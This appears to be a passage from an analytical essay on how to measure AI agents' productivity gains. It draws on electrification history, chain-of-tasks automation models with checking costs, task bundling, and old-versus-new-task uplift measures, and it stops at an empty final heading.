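David had argued that computers, like motors, would raise productivity only after a delay. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes how companies first used personal computers where this required the least organisational change. They gave machines to individuals for local tasks, while the systems the business depended on stayed on mainframes. Productivity statistics also missed some benefits, such as all-night airline reservation desks.

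Data on individual firms fit the argument better than national figures. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as expected from their cost. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. They attribute the difference to slow investments that accompany computers, including changes in organisation, but this is an inference from the timing.

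Another study of large firms, by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), looked at organisation directly. Firms that used more information technology also tended to give employees and teams more authority and to hire more skilled people, and the technology was more productive when combined with those practices. But a comparison between firms can't fully rule out that well-managed firms are simply better at both buying computers and organising work.

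By then many companies had already tried to redesign their work. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, told them to stop using computers to speed up old procedures and to start again from the result they wanted. The best-known example was Ford's North American accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people. Ford's managers had expected new computer systems and tidier procedures to cut that number by about 20%. Then they found that Mazda, a much smaller company, did the same job with five people.

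Ford's clerks had spent much of their time investigating cases where the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice disagreed. In the new process, a buyer entered each order in a database, and the person who received the goods checked them against the order. If they matched, the computer arranged payment and nobody needed an invoice. By Hammer's account, Ford cut staff by 75%. A test of how fast software could match the three documents would have been irrelevant to the new process, which had eliminated the invoice.

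Hammer was selling re-engineering as a consultant, so Ford was a showcase and hardly a typical result. In *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and Champy (1993) estimated, unscientifically by their own account, that 50 to 70% of companies that tried re-engineering did not get the dramatic results they wanted. Many employees came to see it as another name for layoffs, and it went out of fashion in the second half of the 1990s. Hammer later admitted that he had paid too little attention to the people involved. The gain from redesigning work evidently varies a great deal, so one company's success is weak evidence of what the next will gain.

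### Doubts about electricity

Several economic historians doubt that electricity raised productivity as generally as this account suggests. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, at first reported a result fairly favourable to it. The trend of manufacturing productivity had accelerated in line with the spread of electricity in the United States, Britain and Japan, with Germany the only exception.

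Ristuccia and Solomou reached a more negative conclusion in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, which added France and examined British industries in detail. They found that Britain, France and Germany had adopted electricity along similar paths but had very different productivity records. British growth accelerated throughout the interwar period. French growth sped up in the 1920s and stalled in the 1930s, and German growth showed no statistically significant acceleration. Britain's acceleration also came sooner than the theory implies, when its factories still used far less electricity per worker than American ones.

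Ristuccia and Solomou compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in labour productivity was only 0.22, so differences in electricity growth per worker account for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in productivity growth.

This is good evidence against a simple rule that more electricity brings more productivity. It is weaker evidence against the value of redesign, because electricity use is a poor measure of how much a factory changed its layout. A plant could use more power by adding lights and furnaces, and Devine found that unit drive used less energy per unit of output than other ways of driving machines. The British data also cover only five years, during a depression. Nobody seems to have collected data on productivity by factory layout, which would be needed to settle the question.

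Even in the United States, the boom of the 1920s had other causes. David and Wright attribute much of it to the labour market. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and tried harder to keep their workers, many of whom had now been to high school. Ford's assembly line was also spreading then, and investment in new plants was high. British factories electrified too, but output per hour accelerated much less there. The American growth figures therefore can't show how much redesign alone contributed.

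It is also unclear how many technologies follow the pattern. Ristuccia and Solomou cite the economic historian Alexander Field, who surveyed 11 lists of general-purpose technologies and found only steam, electricity and information technology on all of them. Steam is a doubtful case. In 1870, more than 150 years after Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacturing still had two-thirds of Britain's steam power. Devine adds that American manufacturers switched from water to steam without anything like the later changes in factory design. They adopted steam because of its cost and because it was available where and when they needed it, and they largely kept their old way of working.

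### How closely an agent resembles a motor

Some economists expect AI to take effect slowly, as earlier technologies did. Kishtainy argues in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) that AI's full effect will take time and depend partly on organisation. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (2025), DeLong expects many small changes that add up. Baily, Byrne and colleagues leave open the possibility in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025) that generative AI will resemble the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until most people had one.

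David and Wright warned against using electricity as a timetable for computers, because a technology's path depends on decisions people have yet to make. The same caution applies to AI. The history gives good reason to think that testing a technology inside an old process can miss most of its value, but we can't use it to predict how much value such tests would miss for agents or when firms will obtain it. More recent evidence from firms that use AI is more directly relevant.

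One important difference is what the technology replaces. A motor in a shaft-driven factory saved part of the fuel bill, which was at most a few per cent of costs. An agent that does a clerk's job replaces labour, which is the largest cost in many offices. A test based on the clerk's role could therefore capture a much larger share of an agent's value than the fuel test did of the motor's, even if it missed everything redesign would add.

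Agents may also fit existing jobs better than early electric motors fitted existing factories. A motor that turned a line shaft left every machine where it was, with the same belts and the same breakdowns. An agent can read a claims clerk's emails, fill in the same forms and change its approach when a claim is unusual, so it may improve the old process more than the motor did. If so, managers may have less reason to redesign it.

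David's 1990 paper gives a reason to doubt that the delay will be shorter for software, even though firms can change software faster than they can replace a building. A factory eventually wears out and its owner has to decide what to build next, but a company's records and procedures don't wear out, so age alone never forces a redesign. Companies kept adding to the old software on their mainframes for decades without rewriting it for faster machines, and an insurer could keep patching its claims system for just as long.

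AI could make redesign itself faster. An agent can connect the claims system to a weather database, or go through old files to find out why claims get stuck. A manufacturer in 1910 had to wait for one of the few engineers who knew how to lay out an electric factory. But someone with authority still has to decide who approves payments and who is responsible for a wrong one, and employees have to accept the new arrangement. Re-engineering often went wrong for human reasons that faster programming would not have fixed.

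Agents also improve so fast that a redesign may soon be out of date. Factory owners faced a slower version of this problem. During the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines, but by 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to have them. An insurer that divides a claim among seven agents because current models work best on narrow jobs may find, a year or two later, that one newer agent handles the whole claim better.

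## Why can scores on separate tasks mispredict a whole workflow?

An insurer choosing between seven narrow agents and one broad one needs to know what happens when one piece of AI work feeds into the next, which scores on separate tasks don't measure. Adding up those scores gives the right forecast for a whole process only if handing a task to AI costs the same whether people or AI do the tasks around it. The standard economic model of automation makes that assumption. In several recent models that drop it, the same task scores can lead to very different savings, depending on the order of the work, where people check it, and how hard it is to split up a job.

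### The task-based model

The usual starting point is the model that Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They treat work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object or doing a calculation, and ask which of them a computer can do. A task is *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit rules. Output is:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

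Here R is human work on routine tasks, C is the work of computers, N is human work on nonroutine tasks, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the nonroutine work. Because the formula adds R to C, one unit of computing replaces exactly one unit of routine human work, and employers use whichever is cheaper.

*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) presents a general version of the model with many tasks and many groups of workers. Making a smartphone, for example, involves tasks such as design, chip manufacture, assembly and marketing, and each task goes to the workers or machines with a comparative advantage in it. Economists mainly use the model to explain wages, and it has done this well. In American data for 1980 to 2016, the tasks that groups of workers lost to automation or gained from new kinds of work account for 67–84% of the changes in wages between groups.

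An evaluator who accepts this view can test AI on each task separately and add up the savings. Suppose the claims clerk's 20 minutes consist of five four-minute tasks, and an agent can do three of them, each with a one-minute check. The forecast is two tasks at four minutes plus three at one minute, or 11 minutes per claim.

Tasks in these models affect one another's value. In the formula above, for example, cheap routine work makes nonroutine work more productive. But in these models the cost of doing a task by machine doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine did the task before it, and the evaluator's sum relies on that independence. Autor and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they looked at tasks within given jobs and left out changes in how firms organise production.

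### AI chains and the cost of checking

Demirer and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. In their model, a product needs a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm chooses one of three modes for each. In a *manual* step, a worker does the work. In an *augmented* step, AI does the work and a worker checks it. In an *automated* step, AI does the work and passes the result to another AI step without a check. Automated steps can therefore occur only in an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps that always ends with an augmented step.

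Let M be the time a worker needs to do a step by hand, A the time needed to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds. The worker keeps asking until an attempt passes. At a success rate of one in four, that takes four attempts on average, so an augmented step costs A / q. The expected cost of a chain is:

(A for the last step) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

When steps are chained, the worker checks only the last one, but every step has to go right in the same attempt. Adding a step to the chain therefore saves a separate check or some manual work, but it also makes more attempts fail.

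Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three abstract steps. The table shows their numbers, with minutes added as the unit and step names added from a complicated insurance claim.

| Step | By hand | One check of AI's work | AI success rate | Expected time with AI | Cheaper alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the records | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 | By hand |
| Check for fraud | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 | By hand |
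| Write the recommendation | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 | AI |

If each step goes to the clerk or AI, depending on which option takes less time, the clerk gathers the records and checks for fraud, and AI writes the recommendation. The total is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does every step and the clerk checks only the recommendation, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes.

AI ends up doing the fraud check even though the clerk does it in about half the time. Joining just the fraud check to the recommendation would not save time, because that chain takes 14.8 minutes and the two steps take 10.4 separately. The saving comes from the clerk not having to check the records, which AI nearly always gets right and which take as long to check as to gather. The clerk can skip that check only if AI also does the next step, the fraud check.

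The whole chain succeeds in only 26% of attempts, so a measure like METR's 50% time horizon would count the job as beyond the agent's ability. Yet giving the job to the agent cuts the clerk's time by more than half, because a check takes four minutes and doing the work by hand takes 39. METR's horizon leaves out checking time, and GDPval's estimates of savings include it only for one task at a time.

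The size of this gain depends on strong assumptions. One is that failures are random, so a claim that fails now may succeed on the next attempt. But in METR's results, GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt, which suggests that failures aren't purely random.

Suppose that AI either always or never gets a given claim right. The clerk tries the chain once and, if the result is bad, does the whole claim by hand. The expected time is 4 + 0.74 × 39, or about 33 minutes. Using AI only for the recommendation, with the same rule, takes 35.8 minutes, so the chain's advantage shrinks from about 20 minutes to about three.

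The model also assumes that steps fail independently. If AI makes its mistakes on the same few difficult claims, the chain will succeed more often than the product of the three rates, but never more than 30% of the time, which is the success rate of its weakest step. A tester can avoid the assumption by running the whole chain and recording how often it succeeds.

The model also makes checking unrealistically easy by assuming that a check always catches a failure and takes the same time however much work it covers. A clerk who reads a tidy recommendation may not notice that the fraud check was wrong, or may have to reopen the records to find out. In this example, each check could take nine minutes before the chain lost its advantage over giving each step to its cheaper performer. Missed errors are a bigger problem because the model assigns no cost to a wrong payment.

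Demirer and colleagues assume that the firm pays a flat subscription for AI, so retries take the worker's time but don't add to the bill. An insurer that pays by usage would be billed for almost four attempts per claim. Demirer and colleagues point out that charging per use would leave the basic mechanism intact but make long, unreliable chains less attractive.

### The order of the steps

Demirer and colleagues use another example to show that the order of the work can matter even when the steps are identical. Two of its four steps are fairly easy for AI. Each takes eight minutes by hand and six to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. The other two are hard for AI and have the same numbers as the fraud check above. On its own, an easy step takes 8.6 minutes on average with AI, so doing it by hand is slightly faster. For a hard step, doing it by hand is faster by a wider margin.

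| Order of steps | Cheapest arrangement | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, hard, easy, hard | People do everything | 28.0 |
| Easy, easy, hard, hard | AI does both easy steps in a chain | 24.2 |

When the easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and the chain takes 6 / (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16. AI then does half the steps rather than none. Testing each step separately would give the same scores in either order, and adding them up would predict that AI is useless, which is wrong when the easy steps are next to each other.

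The saving in this example is only about 13%, and a firm can't always choose the order. The model takes the order as given, so the two rows are different workflows, not options that one firm can switch between. A real insurer could check for fraud before or after looking up the power cut, because neither check needs the other's result. But it can't settle the final payment before it knows whether the policy covers spoiled food.

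To measure how scattered the AI-friendly steps are, Demirer and colleagues define a *fragmentation index*. They imagine a planner who knows in advance which steps AI will get right on the first attempt. The planner usually turns each unbroken run of successes into a chain with a single check, and pays for each failed step separately. The index is the average cost of this plan. If every check takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, it equals:

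FI = Σ (1 − qᵢ) × min(Mᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σ qᵢ − Σ qᵢ₋₁qᵢ

Only the last sum depends on the order of the steps. It adds the products of neighbouring steps' success rates, so the index is lowest when the reliable steps are next to each other. With success rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, the last sum is 0.54. Putting the two reliable steps first raises it to 1.03, which lowers the index by about half the time one check takes.

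The index is a rough guide to what a firm can achieve. Demirer and colleagues prove that it stays within fixed multiples of the lowest possible cost. Under this formula's conditions, a workflow with an index of 10 could have a minimum cost anywhere between 8 and 40, so an insurer could not use the index to forecast the cost of a particular office.

A firm that knew the times and success rates would not need the index. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but Demirer and colleagues give a method for finding the cheapest one whose calculations grow only with the square of that number. In practice, the times and success rates are the hard part to obtain.

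### Why better AI can change little and then a lot

The arrangement that takes the least time also changes in jumps as AI improves. In a third example, the work has an easy step that takes eight minutes by hand and a hard step that takes six. AI quality runs from 0 to 1. The AI's success rate equals its quality on the easy step and its quality raised to the eleventh power on the hard step, so success on the hard step stays near zero until the AI is very good.

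| AI quality (success on the easy step) | Success on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | Both by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both in a chain | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | 100% | AI does both in a chain | 4.0 |

Raising quality from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 23 points to the score on the hard step and shortens the work by about half a minute. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds a similar 26 points but shortens the work by three minutes. The chain becomes the cheapest arrangement at a quality of about 0.92, a point that Demirer and colleagues call a *reorganisation threshold*. An evaluator who projected savings from the first four rows would badly underestimate the savings in the last two.

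The paper links this pattern to the productivity J-curve, but reorganising is free in its model, so the model explains the slow start but not the initial fall in productivity.

### Fixed jobs and redrawn jobs

All these examples concern the short run, when jobs stay as they are. For the long run, when the firm also redraws them, Demirer and colleagues assume that it pays each worker for every skill the job requires, for as long as the job takes:

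Wage bill for a job = total skill × (total time + hand-off time)

A university pays a professor the full rate for wiping the board, although a lower-paid worker could do it. Giving such chores to another worker saves wages, but it adds a hand-off each time, in which one worker explains the state of the work to the other. Calling someone in during the lecture would cost more than it saved, so the chore stays in the professor's job.

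In one numerical example, a firm has three tasks, here called planning, drafting and review. Planning requires skill 3 and takes one hour, drafting requires skill 1 and takes two hours, and review requires skill 2 and takes two hours. Handing over a plan takes three hours, and handing over a draft takes half an hour. Each worker's cost is the total skill their tasks require multiplied by their hours, including handovers. Three separate workers cost 3 × 4 + 1 × 2.5 + 2 × 2, or 18.5. If one worker both plans and drafts, the cost is 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2, or 18, so the firm combines those two tasks in one job.

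To extend the example, suppose AI takes over the planning, and checking the plan takes an hour but requires only skill 1. Three separate jobs now cost 10.5, while the old arrangement costs 11, so the firm splits the job even though AI hasn't changed the drafting. With other numbers, AI could make jobs broader, and Demirer and colleagues don't predict which will happen in general. In either case, a test of the old planning-and-drafting role would cover a job the firm no longer has.

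Even with redrawn jobs, the model leaves out some of the largest gains that critics of role-based evaluations have in mind. Its set of steps is fixed, but Ford's accounts department made its large saving by getting rid of the invoice. In the model, somebody or something would still have to match it. The model also assumes that steps run one after another and that the firm minimises labour costs, so it misses the benefit of the rebuilt claims office, which ran its checks at the same time. This gets the customer paid sooner without necessarily saving any labour.

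### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the version with fixed jobs, since firms have not yet had time to redraw many jobs. They needed to know whether AI could do each step, whether people actually use AI for it, and where it comes in the sequence. They measured AI's potential using human ratings of whether a language model, with extra software if necessary, would at least halve the time a task takes. They measured actual use with Anthropic's data on the tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude.

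They applied these labels to the tasks of 872 occupations in O\*NET. Because O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They also used a catalogue of 13,482 steps in 525 groups from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose working groups record the activities in processes such as procurement in the order people perform them. These steps had no AI labels, so the researchers gave each one the labels of the O\*NET task with the most similar wording, or none if no task was close enough.

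| Prediction | Occupations, ordered by a language model | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI come in runs | Supported: average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random orders | Supported: average run of 1.16 steps, longer than in random orders |
| A step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do | Supported: 4 to 6 percentage points per adjacent step when comparing similar occupations or activities | Too few similar steps to test |
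| Workflows with scattered AI-friendly steps use AI less | No detectable effect | Supported: use falls by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of fragmentation |

The prediction about scattered steps matters most for evaluators because it concerns whole workflows with the same share of AI-friendly steps, but it held only in the business processes. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the practitioners' order is more accurate. That is plausible, but the process data also have weaknesses. Only 4% of the steps carry a label for actual AI use, compared with 13% in the occupations. Neighbouring steps with similar wording may also match the same O\*NET task and share its label, which could by itself create some clustering.

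The task order is a weak point because GPT-5-mini generated it. A language model might put similar tasks next to each other because they sound alike. Since people tend to use AI for similar tasks, this could make AI-assisted tasks look consecutive when they aren't in real work. Demirer and colleagues checked by giving GPT-5-mini shuffled lists from 345 documented processes. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the right order, against 50% by guessing, and reproduced the whole sequence in 24% of cases.

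They also tested it on computer logs of eight real processes, including hospital care for sepsis and loan applications. It ordered 79% of all pairs of steps correctly and 68% of neighbouring pairs. Some of its mistakes came from terse labels. In a log of travel expenses, it put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, but the label referred to the finance system's second-to-last step.

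These checks show that the generated order contains real information, but about three in ten neighbouring pairs come out backwards. Such random mistakes would tend to hide an effect of fragmentation, so not finding one for occupations is not strong evidence against it. The finding about runs is also somewhat fragile. When the researchers kept only frequently performed tasks, runs were clearly longer than in random orders in just four of 12 versions of the sample.

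A chat with Claude is also very different from an automated chain inside a firm. Someone who uses Claude for two neighbouring tasks may read every answer before going on, and the data would still show two consecutive AI-assisted tasks. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, which fit the chain model but also fit a simpler explanation, that people use a convenient tool for a stretch of related work. An experiment that varied the order of steps or the placement of checks could distinguish the two explanations.

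### Weak links and exceptions

In the chain model, a failed attempt adds time, but the finished product is always good. In other models, failures can lower the product's quality. The best known is the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Autor explains in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) that in this model the failure of any one step ruins the whole product, and that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

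If a product needs ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time, 60% of the products are good. At 99% per step, 90% are good. A four-point gain on every task test therefore means a 30-point gain in the share of good products.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker whose time is limited. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has eight hours for four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the product is the four qualities multiplied together. At two hours per task, the value is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16.

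Now suppose a machine does each task at quality 2, the same as the worker. If it takes one task, the worker has 2.67 hours for each of the other three, and the value rises to about 38. If it takes two tasks, the value is 64. If it takes all four, the value is 16 again. If each task were tested separately, the machine and the worker would score the same, and there would seem to be no gain from using both. The example exaggerates the gain, because doubling the time on a task rarely doubles its quality, but a smaller benefit from extra time would have the same kind of effect.

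Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common measures of AI exposure, which average over the tasks in a job, overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once even if AI improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their chain model, in which automation jumps because neighbouring steps can share a check. The tasks need not be neighbours in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, because the worker can move time between any of them.

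Task scores can also mislead when the cases that AI can't handle take longer than the rest. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, notes that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show the cost of the remaining ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 insurance claims are routine and take a clerk 10 minutes each, while the other 20 take an hour each. The routine claims then take 800 of the clerk's 2,000 minutes. An agent that settles all of them handles 80% of the cases but removes only 40% of the work, not counting the time people spend checking the agent's work or sorting the claims.

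### What holds a job together

An agent that does a task reliably may still save a firm little if the firm can't separate that task from the rest of the job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can either assist with or take over. In a *weak bundle*, splitting the tasks is cheap, so AI takes over one and the human job shrinks. In a *strong bundle*, splitting them is expensive, so AI assists the worker and the job survives. Two occupations with the same task scores can therefore change in very different ways.

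In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano names three things that make the tasks in a job hard to separate. The first is unpredictable demand, as when a routine customer service call turns into a complicated dispute halfway through. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm told Wu that separating the delicate parts of calls from the routine ones would mean switching between AI and people too often. The second is that doing one task can improve another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking to the patient. The third is responsibility, because when AI drafts and a person signs, it is hard to tell whose mistake ruined the result.

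Garicano's main examples are travel agents and accountants. Employment of American travel agents is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, because customers could easily book flights without them. In 2013 a study by Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of being automated, yet official projections show the occupation growing by 5% through 2034. Employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose tasks are easier to separate, is projected to fall by 6%. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because Garicano chose them knowing how they had turned out. A proper test would measure, before AI arrives, how hard jobs are to split.

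Radiologists are still in demand despite AI's performance on their individual tasks, but the reason is hard to identify. Willison (2025) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who knew of no task at which human radiologists still beat AI and suggested that treating jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. A Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance summary of a talk by Garicano attributes radiologists' high pay and strong hiring to the way their work combines talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (West, 2025) instead attributes the job's survival to the law, which forbids patients to replace a radiologist with AI. Because either explanation could account for the job's survival, that survival can't show how much combining the tasks protects the job from automation.

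Technology can also change how strong a bundle is. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models jobs whose pay depends on their most expert task. In the model, automation splits a job if the machine has standard interfaces that let someone else easily take over its output. It can widen a job if running the machine requires knowledge that only the current worker has. In the claims office, a fraud-checking agent that returns a standard form might let the insurer divide the remaining work among several people. An agent that keeps asking about the customer's history would be better run by the handler who knows the case.

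According to Gans, research that relates workers' outcomes to AI exposure without accounting for redesign can err in either direction, so researchers have to measure how jobs have actually changed. Evaluations based on task scores can also err in either direction. The three-step chain saves far more work than an evaluator would predict from its separate scores, while an agent that settles 80% of claims may save only 40% of the work. An evaluator who knows only that the office will reorganise can't tell whether the task scores are too high or too low.

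## Should gains be measured on the old tasks or the new ones?

People change what they do once AI makes some of their tasks quicker, so even an evaluator who could measure time savings perfectly would have to decide which tasks to count. With agents doing most of the assessing, the claims office might investigate small suspicious claims that it used to pay without question. Measuring gains on the work the office did before it had agents can give a very different result from measuring them on the work it does now.

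### The old list, the new list and the value

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish three kinds of *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises the speed or value of work. *Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI work if they had AI. *Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer their present work would take without it. If a person does x units of a task and each unit takes t hours, with 0 for the time before AI and 1 for the time after, then:

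uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

Each sum covers everything the person does, including tasks that don't involve AI. Both formulas use the same hours per task and differ only in the list of tasks.

*Uplift in value* is the value a person produces with AI divided by the value the same person produced without it in the same hours. This works for things like profits or the number of papers written. If value has no natural unit, one can ask instead how much longer the person would need without AI to produce something equally good. Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

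uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose AI would let a worker do the old mix of tasks 1.33 times over in a normal day. A worker who picks a different mix instead must value it at least as much, so value has risen by a factor of at least 1.33. Now suppose the new mix would take 1.5 times as long without AI. Before AI, the worker could have done two-thirds as much of the new mix in a day but chose the old mix, so the old day's work was worth at least two-thirds of the new day's. Value has therefore risen by a factor of at most 1.5.

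Statisticians face the same problem when they choose a basket of goods for a price index. If coffee doubles in price and tea doesn't, some people switch to tea. The rise in the cost of their old basket overstates how much worse off they are because it ignores the switch, while the rise in the cost of their new basket understates it because they have already cut back on coffee. The economist Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two. For a worker using AI, the hours each task takes are the equivalent of prices, and those hours have fallen.

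METR illustrates the three measures with a software engineer who has eight hours a day for writing documents and making code changes. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer does best by spending four hours on each, both before and after AI. A document always takes an hour. AI cuts the time for a code change from one hour to half an hour in the first version of the example, and from five hours to one in the second.

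| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 code changes | 4 documents, 0.8 code changes |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 code changes | 4 documents, 4 code changes |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 / 6 hours, or +33% | 8 / 4.8 hours, or +67% |
| Uplift in value | √32 / √16, or +41% | √16 / √3.2, or +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 / 8 hours, or +50% | 24 / 8 hours, or +200% |

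In the first version, an evaluator who used the wrong list of tasks would be off by less than ten percentage points. In the second, measuring on the old tasks would understate the gain by almost half, and measuring on the new ones would overstate it by more than half. The choice of tasks therefore matters more as agents get faster.

Where the value falls between the limits depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. If every code change needed its own document, the engineer in the first version could not spend more of their time on code, and value would rise by 33%. If code and documents were interchangeable, the engineer would stop writing documents, and value would double.

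### Cadillac tasks

The upper limit can be far too high when AI makes a slow task very quick. An earlier draft of *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) compares this to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. People who now drive Cadillacs have not saved the old price of a Cadillac, because they would never have paid it. METR uses the name *Cadillac task* for work people do only because AI has made it quick.

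One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. Each app would previously have taken him months and now took minutes, so the uplift on these new tasks was enormous. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

Cunningham's draft shows how far such tasks can distort a total. Suppose an invention cuts the price of gold by 99%, and a person who never bought gold now spends 1% of their yearly income on things made of it. At the old price, that gold would have cost a whole year's income, so everything they now buy would have cost 1.99 times their income. But the person is far from twice as rich, because the steel and bronze they used before served nearly as well.

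A Cadillac task can still be useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Four years would overstate the gain, because Anthropic had not thought the job worth that much of anyone's time. But the job may well have been worth much more than the time the engineer spent overseeing it.

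In a METR survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three questions about the value of their work gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. The theory implies a gap in this direction, though METR had expected a larger one. Such a gap can arise because researchers, for example, can now build small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on such a site and gets no other help from AI appears to work 3.9 times as fast (0.9 + 0.1 × 30).

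The survey's results are self-reported, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by 40 percentage points on average. The survey is better evidence that gains in speed and value differ than of the size of either gain.

### When the order breaks down

Cunningham and Whitfill conclude that uplift in value lies between the other two by assuming that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that people know how much AI helps, because the developers thought it had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much.

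Such mistakes can reverse the order. Suppose, in a variation on METR's example, that AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for code, but the engineer believes it helps enormously with code. The engineer therefore spends seven hours a day on code and one on documents, and produces seven code changes and two documents. Uplift on the old tasks is still 33%, because four of each would take six hours with AI instead of eight. Uplift on the new tasks is 12.5%, because the day's work would have taken nine hours without AI. Value has fallen by about 6% under the square-root formula.

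METR lists other reasons why people may not choose the work that is most valuable today. For instance, they may be practising with a tool because they hope the practice will help later, or their employer may reward the wrong things. Dividing a day into tasks is also partly arbitrary, so two evaluators could draw up different lists for the same person.

Workers may also not use the time they save to produce more. *Formal Uplift* assumes that people put all their hours into something they value or, in one version, that they value leisure in itself. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation between the time workers saved with AI and the extra output they produced. Workers spent much of the saved time on leisure at work and on other tasks. They may well have gained from this, but an employer that looked only at output would have seen little change.

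### What this means for tests of agents

Cunningham and Whitfill write about people who decide how to spend their own time and don't discuss whether agent tests should use roles or redesigned workflows. Applying their result to that choice is an inference, but a fairly natural one. A role-based evaluation such as GDPval takes its tasks from the old list, while a test built from work that a firm gives to agents because they do it well takes its tasks from the new list. If the order holds, the first tends to understate AI's gain and the second to overstate it.

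Suppose agents in the claims office cut the human time per claim from 20 minutes to four. The insurer then has them write every customer a detailed letter explaining the decision. The insurer never sent these letters before because a clerk would have needed 30 minutes to write one, but a person can check an agent's letter in a minute. The office is five times as productive on the old tasks (20 / 4) and ten times as productive on the new ones, which include the letter (50 / 5). If most customers throw the letter away, the fivefold figure is much closer to the real gain.

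The letter also shows how a test of a redesigned workflow could overstate the gains from the redesign. The 30 minutes are a real human baseline for writing a letter, but an evaluator who measured them carefully could still double the apparent gain. Counting settled claims instead would avoid this mistake but miss any benefit to the customers who do read the letter.

Measuring gains in real work on the old tasks understates them, but a test can have other errors that push its score above the true gain, even if every task comes from the clerk's old job. For example, a test that supplies complete files and leaves out the time people spend checking may show agents assessing claims much faster than they could in the office.

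Randomised trials have this problem too, because someone still has to choose the tasks. METR pays software developers to bring their own work to its trials and then decides at random whether they may use AI for each task. In a survey METR (2026) reported in February, 30 to 50% of developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the trial would underestimate the gain on the work developers now do.

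### An estimate from conversations with Claude

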